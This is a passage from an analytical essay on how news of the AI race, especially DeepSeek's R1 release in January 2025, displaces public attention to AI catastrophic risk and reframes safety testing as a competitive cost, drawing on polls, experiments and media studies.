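This is good evidence that unrelated news can displace coverage of a danger and that policy suffers as a result. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek, because news of a rival's AI model is more closely related to AI risk than the Olympics are to earthquakes, and related news made coverage more likely. When Eisensee and Strömberg tested for fatigue, they found that networks that had just covered a disaster were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover another of the same type on a different continent within three days.

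### Worry and attention during COVID-19

Issues could also displace each other in people's minds. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to climate change in 2006, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry reduces existing ones. COVID-19 was an unusually large test of this hypothesis. It became the main concern of much of the world within weeks, but gave people no reason to think that global warming had become less serious.

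Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from what people talked about. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh studied Twitter from 2019 to 2021 and found fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, although more people were using Twitter than before the pandemic. The climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger when case numbers rose.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues, however, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later examined attention and worry separately, and found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not. The limited resource therefore seems to have been attention rather than worry.

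If AI follows the same pattern, a competitive news shock should reduce attention to catastrophic risk but leave concern about it roughly unchanged. YouGov's figures of 36% and 37% before and after DeepSeek appeared fit that prediction, but they would also fit if the shock had not displaced any attention. Concern about AI may also be less stable than concern about climate change, because newer opinions may be easier to change. By 2020 many people had held a view on climate change for decades, whereas most had been thinking about AI for no more than two years when DeepSeek appeared.

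### How quickly a shock fades

A displaced issue regains attention as the new story loses its appeal. In the simplest model, the new story loses a fixed fraction of its attention in each period, so A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h), where A₀ is the attention at the peak and h is the half-life. Researchers who have fitted curves to real data have generally found less regular decay.

In 2007, Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman published a study of Digg, a website where about a million users voted for news stories. They found that a story's novelty declined as a stretched exponential, exp(−(t/τ)^β), with β around 0.4, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. The half-life was roughly an hour, but that is for links on a fast-moving website and is weak evidence of how long a country stays interested in an issue.

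In 2008, Riley Crane and Didier Sornette examined the daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. After a sudden burst caused by something outside the site, views fell as a power law, in proportion to 1/t^k, where t is the time since the burst. The exponent k was about 0.6 when viewers readily shared the video, because each wave of viewers brought another, and about 1.4 when they seldom shared it, so the burst soon ended.

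Cristian Candia and colleagues studied much slower forgetting in 2019, using songs, films, biographies, patents and academic papers. They assumed that attention starts as conversation, which dies out at rate p and passes into written and other records at rate r, and that the records lose their audience at a slower rate, q. Starting from attention N, total attention after time t is:

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

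Conversation sustained attention to music for about 5.6 years and to biographies for 20 to 30 years. Attention to a news shock fades far sooner, but the slower decline that follows matters for warnings about AI because books, reports and laws can keep an idea available after most people have stopped talking about it, much as the agencies Downs described outlive the interest that created them.

An example with invented numbers shows what these curves imply. Suppose each story gets a share of a fixed amount of room in proportion to its weight, meaning its appeal to editors and readers. A story about AI risk has weight 10, and all other stories together have weight 90, so the risk story gets 10% of the room. A competing news shock with weight 100 then reduces that share to 10/200, or 5%. As the shock's weight W(t) falls, the risk story's share is 10/(100 + W(t)). The table compares weekly halving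 of W(t) with W(t) = 100/(1 + t)^k, where t is in days and k is each of Crane and Sornette's two exponents.

| Time since the peak | Shock halves every week | Power law, k = 0.6 | Power law, k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 week | 6.7% | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| 2 weeks | 8.0% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 4 weeks | 9.4% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| 13 weeks | 10.0% | 9.4% | 10.0% |

If the rival story's weight halves every week, the risk story regains most of its share within a month. If people keep passing the rival story around, this takes about three months. Discussion of DeepSeek provides some evidence about which curve is more realistic. But the share returns towards 10% in every column, because the shock doesn't change the risk story's weight.

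Attention lost purely to displacement therefore recovers, usually within weeks, so a lasting decline must have another cause. The news may have made the warnings less persuasive. If the risk story's weight fell from 10 to 6, its share would settle at 6.3% after the shock had gone. New shocks may also arrive before the old ones have faded. If each shock's weight halved every week and a new shock of weight 100 arrived every four weeks, the share would average about 7.6% indefinitely. AI companies release models often enough to make that a real possibility, though few releases cause as much alarm as DeepSeek did.

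Renewed attention to an issue does not help a particular story that was passed over earlier. Of the disasters that reached the American evening news, 85% appeared on only one day, and coverage was most likely within the first few days. News of an Indian storm was displaced by a school shooting and did not return once the shooting was old news. A report on a failed AI safety test could lose its audience in the same way, even if average coverage soon returned to normal.

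### Crowding out within AI

Most tests of crowding out within AI have examined whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In 2023 many critics argued that it did. Their most careful argument was that people and institutions have finite attention. They do, but interest in extinction could take attention from sport or celebrity news instead, or lead people to learn about AI's other harms.

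In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more in every case.

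These experiments provide strong evidence about concern but only weak evidence about attention. The researchers showed participants the headlines, so the warnings never had to compete for space, and then asked about the harms by name. A person might rate bias as a serious worry when asked and still read less about it in a month full of articles on extinction. The COVID-19 research found this same difference between worry and attention.

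Behavioural data from 2023 fill some of that gap. After the warnings of that spring, critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Google searches provide a rougher test. In a regression that controlled for general interest in AI, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly. Searches rose by 0.3 standard deviations for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and by 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry. For the other ten topics, the association could have been zero. The regression can't establish cause, because one news event can make people search for several of these topics at once.

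Funders did not move away from present harms either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so any cuts might have come later. The clearest sign of crowding out was the British AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers had said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms.

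*Setting the AI Agenda*, the Swedish study described in the first section, suggests that extinction was too small a subject to crowd out much else. It found 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. Only 11 made long-term risk a central argument, compared with 31 for short-term risk and 32 for no risk at all. One mathematician was responsible for four of those 11. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces and non-governmental organisations wrote 10, but none of these warned of long-term risk. With so few advocates in the press, the subject could nearly vanish from the opinion pages if one or two of them turned to something else, even without competing news.

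Competing news might also do less to reduce attention to an issue that already gets little coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that Swedes came to see issues as more important when the news covered them more, but only if those issues were already prominent in the news. If this holds for AI catastrophe, losing a few of the small number of articles about it would barely change how important people think it is.

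None of these studies tested whether news of a race displaces talk of extinction, and their results may not apply to that case. People who worry about biased AI and people who worry about extinction can both want stricter rules for AI companies, so attention to one concern can help the other. But news that China is catching up is often a reason to loosen the rules. A direct test could randomly assign people to see a headline about a rival's breakthrough, one about a sporting event, or none, and then let them choose what to read from a list of articles that included a warning about AI. Asking them an open-ended question a week later would show whether any loss of salience had lasted.

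### Why an abstract danger is easy to displace

Competing news most affects coverage of stories that editors consider optional. Stories about AI catastrophe are probably often among these, because they rarely have a date, a place or a victim. Television has long favoured sudden and visible dangers, which puts even droughts at a disadvantage, although they have victims whom reporters can interview. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one.

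*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction mobilise so few people. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI sounds unrealistic. They also engage less with information they can't relate to their own lives. The first explanation relies on terror management theory, in which reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. It is the weakest of the three, because Many Labs 4, a replication project involving 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce a well-known finding of that theory.

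In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

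Because this method forces people to choose, it can show that existential risk was the least persuasive theme, but not that the messages had no effect. It also relies on people's own reports of what would move them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, which casts some doubt on the winning theme too. The researchers came from advocacy and campaign organisations with a professional interest in finding a message that works, but they wanted governments to reduce catastrophic risk and had no obvious reason to prefer this result.

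Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they also concern mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues suspected that international tension had raised the scores, but the result also suggests that the vagueness of a threat puts people off more than its scale. Most people can picture an attack with a biological weapon more easily than a loss of control over AI. Online searches fit this explanation, since few people searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

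When another story takes over the news, an article about a vague danger can wait longer than one about a specific event. News of a flood is old within a week, but an article about losing control of AI is usually as relevant in March as it was in January. An editor who drops it to make room for DeepSeek can still run it later, provided the editor still thinks the danger is worth an article after weeks of stories about who is winning the AI race.

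## How news of a race changes what the danger seems to mean

A rival's advance can change an editor's mind about which danger matters most, without any evidence that AI has become safer. It makes caution look like a disadvantage, and after a while falling behind seems to be the danger worth writing about.

### How a warning becomes a reason to hurry

Suppose an American company has a new model ready and plans three more months of safety tests. At first the delay costs some revenue, which few people outside the company notice. Then newspapers report that a Chinese developer has nearly caught up, and everyone can see that the rival could take the lead during any week of testing. People start to describe the tests in terms of that risk. A senator giving a speech calls them three months handed to China, where an engineer would call them a check for dangerous behaviour. Eventually people see losing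 the lead as the disaster to avoid and the tests as a cause of it.

Everyone in this story can accept that the model might be dangerous. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by Δp and raises the chance of losing the lead by Δq, and let C and L be how bad those outcomes would be. The delay is worthwhile if Δp × C is greater than Δq × L. The numbers below are invented.

| | Benefit of delay (Δp × C) | Cost of delay (Δq × L) | Delay? |
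|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2% × 100 = 2 | 5% × 20 = 1 | Yes |
| The rival seems closer | 2% × 100 = 2 | 15% × 20 = 3 | No |
| Losing seems catastrophic too | 2% × 100 = 2 | 15% × 100 = 15 | No |

Delay has the same benefit in every row, so a person could accept every warning about AI and still come to oppose the tests.

The second and third rows differ in how well the news justifies a change of mind. If the rival really is closer, a delay is more likely to cost the lead, so anyone who changes their mind for that reason is responding to evidence. But a report that a Chinese model scores well on coding tests contains almost no information about how bad it would be for China to lead. When L rises after such a report, people have usually changed their view of what the contest is about.

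### Sputnik and the missile gap

Americans went through something similar in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Within a year Congress had created NASA and put federal money into science teaching in the name of national defence.

The "missile gap" was a clearer example because the Soviet lead did not exist. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States. The American build-up continued anyway. The people involved knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and the supposed gap made building more missiles look like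 the way to prevent it.

More American missiles could plausibly deter a Soviet attack, and a faster American AI programme might deter China. But the analogy fails for accidents, because a faster programme can't deter them and the system that escapes control might be American.

Americans are also less confident about this race than they were about the race to the Moon. According to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), nearly half of Americans in 1965 thought their country was ahead of Russia in space, while only 15% in 2025 were confident that the US would have the most advanced AI in ten years. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 1965 question was about the present and the 2025 question was about the future.

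### The case against the race frame

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls the result of this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race because each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that officials and companies use this belief strategically. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Vice President JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris a month before OpenAI's statement that too much regulation could kill the industry.

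These arguments are older than the DeepSeek shock. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, wrote that the leading AI companies and their investors had shifted over the previous two years from talking about benefits and safety to describing a zero-sum contest. DeepSeek gave people who already held this view a vivid new example. In Washington, the argument also works for almost any purpose. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the China specialist Samm Sacks says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

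A company's interest in looser rules is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument have legitimate concerns. Abiri's better point is that the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three assumptions, which roughly match the terms in the table above.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to trade lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. If he is right, losing the lead matters less, because whoever holds it won't hold it for long. But advocates of speed can cite the same figures, because a country could easily lose such a short-lived lead during a long delay.

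The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, and a review of that field by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found generally small effects on competitiveness. That may not carry over to AI. Requiring companies to disclose their safety plans might barely delay them, but a six-month pause would delay their work by six months, however well Congress drafted it.

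The third claim is that racing makes a country safer on balance. Abiri argues that it makes countries less safe, first by leaving them open to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, later by helping small groups make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. Rivals can also soon copy the dangerous capabilities. This is his strongest argument, because most of the harm from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control would not stop at the border of the country that caused it.

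### The case that speed is a safety measure

Someone who takes catastrophic risk just as seriously can reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose China would build the same dangerous system a few months later, and with less care. An American delay would then change who builds it first without making the world much safer, so Δp would be close to zero. It could even be negative if the less careful developer took the lead. A government with the most capable AI could also use it for cyberattacks or war. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) notes that Joe Biden, who favored AI safety rules much more than Trump did, also wanted to keep the technology from China for that reason. On this view, a lead helps with safety because a company nine months ahead of its rival can spend six months on testing without falling behind.

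The argument that speed is a safety measure depends on how close the rival is, how careful it would be, and whether it would keep going at the same speed if the leader slowed down. A lead makes people safer only if the leader eventually uses some of it to take precautions, and each new report that the rival is catching up is a reason to put that off. Advocates of speed should be able to say how large a lead would be enough for them to stop and test. If they can't, it is hard to see how their position differs in practice from racing.

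### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis in 2026 of what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which found an average gap of about seven months. The second builds on a calculation by IFP, an American think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which, on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk suggests that the full benefit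 of following may be a little larger, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply, copy proven techniques and steal secrets. The newsletter calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

If the estimate is right, a slowdown by American companies would also slow Chinese developers, contrary to the common picture of a race in which the second runner keeps going while the first one rests. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Cuts in computing power would reduce the lead more, but less than people might expect. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth about 13/4 months, so American companies that gave up half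 their computing power would lose just over three months of that lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would take away much of the lead but probably not all of it.

These figures are inferences, and IFP had little direct evidence about distillation. They are also averages, and Chinese developers seem to have gained most from drafting in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself. The gap with American developers is smallest there, which is a concern because a model that codes well can also help people attack computer systems. The author would add about two months to the American lead because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best ones internal for months.

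Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American releases. An American slowdown would then slow them less, so each month of it would shrink the American lead by more.

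The premise behind the race frame is partly true. China is close enough that a pause of several years could lose the lead, but the estimate gives little support to the claim that a few months of testing would do so. Politicians who cite China against every proposal for caution treat a short delay and a long pause as the same choice.

### What Americans think about the race

Most Americans don't share ChinaTalk's view of who is ahead. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two countries were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

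Believing that China is ahead in AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people want to race. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead, by 43% to 30%, but only 34% of Democrats told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. Women were also more likely than men to think China was ahead, and less likely to think American leadership very important. These are comparisons between groups, so they can't show what the individuals who think China is ahead want. But they suggest that news of a rival's success doesn't change how people see the danger unless they also have a reason to see that success as a threat. Republicans regularly hear such a reason from Trump, who has said that the country is in a race for "global dominance".

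The clearest evidence on how Americans weigh the danger against the race comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which the research firm Public First conducted online on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the main results, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives more detail on how the results split by vote.

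| | All adults | Harris voters (2024) | Trump voters (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development for the benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

The 63% consists of 17% who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17% chose "almost certain". The two groups were ten points apart on whether the danger was real and fourteen points apart on a pause. Reframing would produce a wider gap on the pause, because people would agree about the danger and disagree about what to do, but this four-point difference could easily be chance. The margin of error is 2.2 points for the full sample and larger for each group of voters.

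The pause question didn't mention a rival, and respondents favoured a pause by 17 points. Politico also asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. Respondents were "split" on that question, and Trump voters in particular gave priority to keeping the lead, according to a Politico passage quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). This is about as close as any poll has come to showing the effect of the race frame, since the same people seem to have become less willing to slow down once a question mentioned falling behind. However, it wasn't an experiment, and the two questions differed in other ways, including that one asked about a pause and the other about slowing down.

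### How much depends on the question

Other polls that mention a rival find far more support for caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly", and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

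That 73% is 25 points higher than support for a pause in Politico's poll, taken a few days earlier. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a week. Hardly anyone opposes developing AI responsibly, and agreeing with it doesn't commit respondents to giving anything up, whereas a pause is a specific policy with an obvious downside. So the Reuters/Ipsos question shows which value people rank higher, while Politico's shows more about what they would do.

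Pollsters can also frame the question as a race. TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, asked how concerned people were that other countries were moving faster in AI, "potentially threatening America's long term security and global leadership". Of those who answered, 30% were very concerned and 39% somewhat concerned. The question includes both the rival's advance and a reason to fear it, but no danger from AI itself. Even if nobody changed their mind, a newspaper could report that 69% of Americans fear losing the AI race, and ten months later that 73% put safety first.

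*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a fairer test, because the question told voters that stricter AI rules might hand the lead to China. The polling firm Change Research put it to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority still preferred the stricter rules, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, only about eight weeks after attention to DeepSeek peaked, when a majority wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. If the shock persuaded many voters to put the race before safety, the effect either wore off quickly or was too small to change the majority view.

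In the same March 2025 survey, most voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans in mid-September thought the country must develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was to slow AI down rather than stop it. Many people evidently want both, which is consistent if they think the US can go more slowly and still stay ahead, and they may be correct about that if ChinaTalk's estimate is right.

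When people rate goals separately, they rate competition well below control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, said she couldn't see why China's pursuit of AI should stop Americans from being more humane about it.

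### What experiments have tested

Experiments assign people to different messages or choices at random, so they can separate the effect of framing AI as a race from the traits of people who already see it that way, which is hard to do with polls.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest relevant survey experiment in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently of who was choosing, the researchers could estimate how much each one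 affected the choice.

Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This effect was roughly four times as large as either of the other two, and it was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. The preference for safety was clear but modest, and much smaller than the margins in the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls.

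The proposals didn't mention a rival, so the experiment shows what people prefer when they haven't been told about a race. Respondents were thinking about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not extinction. But one result may reflect the effect of competition. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, whereas Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with research on trade and the environment, where people's views reflect their country's competitive position.

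Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety less strongly than other respondents. In Pew's survey, half of graduates thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 39% of people without a degree. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* similarly reports that people who hadn't studied beyond high school rated it lower than others did. Most members of Congress and their staff belong to the group that cares more about leading, so the race frame may influence policy more than polls of the whole public suggest.

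Few experiments have tested messages about a race directly. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports one from before ChatGPT, in which Americans were randomly assigned to read different messages about an arms race with China. Most of the messages did little to change people's preferences. One message led to 27% less agreement that the US should invest more in military AI, and its readers were more likely to think that such investment was incompatible with cooperating with China. GovAI concluded that warnings about an arms race have to spell out the trade-offs. That fits the later polls, in which people support both leading and slowing down until they are asked to choose.

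*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* found that messages about a Chinese threat moved the foreign policy preferences of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever delivered them. The experiment was not about AI, but if the same were true of AI, a shock should push both parties towards racing, and the present gap between them would need another explanation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment on a web forum, described a sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI, but it asked participants whether they would authorise a military strike and did not ask about safety tests.

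Nobody seems to have shown randomly chosen people news of a rival's advance and then measured their support for AI safety. A good experiment would measure both how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would accept a delay. If only their willingness to accept a delay changed, that would be reframing as the table describes it. If they also came to think AI less dangerous, the news would be affecting their support in some other way. It would also help to give one group the news alone and another the same news with a politician's warning about losing, since the warning seems to matter more, based on Pew's figures.

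### How the news reads in China

A Chinese success that alarms Americans is good news for many Chinese readers, so it can't have the same effect in China. The equivalent shock there would be an American breakthrough or new American limits on chip sales. Abiri finds that officials and companies in both countries cite national security to argue against restraint, and Werner warned that American talk of us against them gives China a reason to join a risky race. So a speech that changes how American voters see the danger may also lead Chinese officials to conclude that the Americans won't slow down.

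Lowy Institute's *The real AI gap between China and the West* argues that the Chinese state justifies its AI policy with a national mission, the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", while Western debate starts from risk. If so, news of a race may also change how AI is framed less in China, because AI is already presented there as a national project. This contrast is easy to overstate, however, since support for regulating AI in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment was as strong in China as in Britain and the United States. Chinese participants also leaned towards safety over innovation, as participants did in the other countries, though the Chinese result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

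*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, as the least likely cause of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm. The students are a small and privileged group, and they were surveyed before DeepSeek became famous.

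American anxiety about the AI race has itself become news in Hong Kong. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, reported Pew's finding that more than a third of Americans thought China was winning. It presented the survey as a sign of the intensifying race before Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping. At the time, China was half a year or more behind, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

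The Chinese students were also fairly open to working with the US, and 60.7% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless the two countries cooperated. American voters were more divided when Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. They favoured coordination by 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring that the US act alone.

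## DeepSeek in January 2025: how large the shock was and what it displaced

Most arguments about how news of a rival's advance affects support for AI safety rely on DeepSeek. The case is useful because the news was enormous and researchers can date it to the day. But its effect is hard to isolate, because the news broke in the first week of a new American presidency and public argument about AI catastrophe had already cooled over the previous year.

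### From the release to the market fall

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it to do this largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. This meant people did not have to write most of the solutions for it to copy. Its results were close to those of OpenAI's o1, though OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters, and DeepSeek offered it free in a phone app.

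Much of the excitement came from the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million. That figure belongs to an earlier model. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the general-purpose model that it later turned into R1, with this calculation:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

A chip-hour is one hour's use of one Nvidia H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and $2 is an assumed rental price. The $6 million covers only the final training run of V3. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, which would have cost about $61 million at a guessed price of $30,000 each. The further training that produced R1 was an additional cost, though DeepSeek later put it at only $294,000. The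 $6 million was a reasonable estimate of the cost of the final training run, but it misled people who compared it with everything an American company spends on AI.

Few people outside the field noticed the release. Donald Trump took office the same day and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. On the 21st he announced Stargate, a company that he said would invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, adds that China had announced an AI investment fund on the 19th. American stock markets were closed on the 20th for a public holiday, then traded for four days before the crash.

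By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, and investors began to sell technology shares. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* puts the fall in Nvidia's shares at 17% and the loss across American markets at roughly $1 trillion. Investors were worried about profits rather than the safety of AI. They reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if a Chinese company could match OpenAI with fewer and weaker ones.

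The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", and Alexandr Wang, the head of the American firm Scale AI, called DeepSeek a wake-up call for America. Columbia Journalism Review observed that much of the press also treated the story as one about competition with China. AllSides' *What is DeepSeek?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek limited new registrations on the same Monday and blamed a cyberattack. Many people who had just heard of the app therefore could not try it.

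The public took a week to notice, probably in part because a technical report means little to most people. Anyone can try a free app, and its place at the top of a chart is easy to report. The inauguration and Stargate also filled the news in the days after the release. The loss of $590 billion then gave editors a dramatic number and brought in business and political reporters. This looks like the feedback between public arenas that Hilgartner and Bosk described, since talk about the app seems to have unsettled investors, whose selling produced more talk.

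The delay also shows that the alarm depended little on new information. Investors reacted to the $6 million figure a month after it was published and a week after R1 was released.

### How widely the news spread

The most detailed study of the burst is *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, by three researchers at the University of Colorado. They searched for "deepseek" or "deep seek" in posts by 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky from 1 January to 1 March 2025. Six groups had an interest in AI, and the other eleven were people in academic fields from economics to marine biology. The researchers found the groups through starter packs, which are lists of accounts that users recommend to one another.

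They then fitted a model from the study of epidemics. A user counts as "infected" for 24 hours after posting about DeepSeek. Other users can catch the subject from people they follow or from outside news:

rate of starting to post = βe + μ

Here e is the number of currently infected accounts a user follows, β is how strongly each one draws the user in, and μ is the rate at which people respond directly to outside news. To estimate μ for 27 January, the researchers looked only at users who followed no infected accounts, since those users could not have picked up the subject from accounts they followed. They summarised the spread within each group as R₀ = (β/γ) × λ, where γ is the rate at which people stop posting and λ reflects how densely the group's members follow one another. When R₀ is above 1, talk can grow through the network without further news.

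| Group | Posted about DeepSeek | Direct response on 27 January, as a multiple of normal | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interest in AI | 21.1% | 52 | 1.43 |
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 | 1.08 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 | 1.40 |
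| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 | 0.74 |

The groups closest to AI reacted first, posting slightly more about DeepSeek after 20 January, while those further away hardly reacted until the 27th. Ten of the eleven groups with reliable estimates then peaked within a few hours of one another on 28 January. The proportional increase among sociologists and anthropologists looks very large because they had almost never mentioned DeepSeek before, and fewer than 3% of them posted about it even then.

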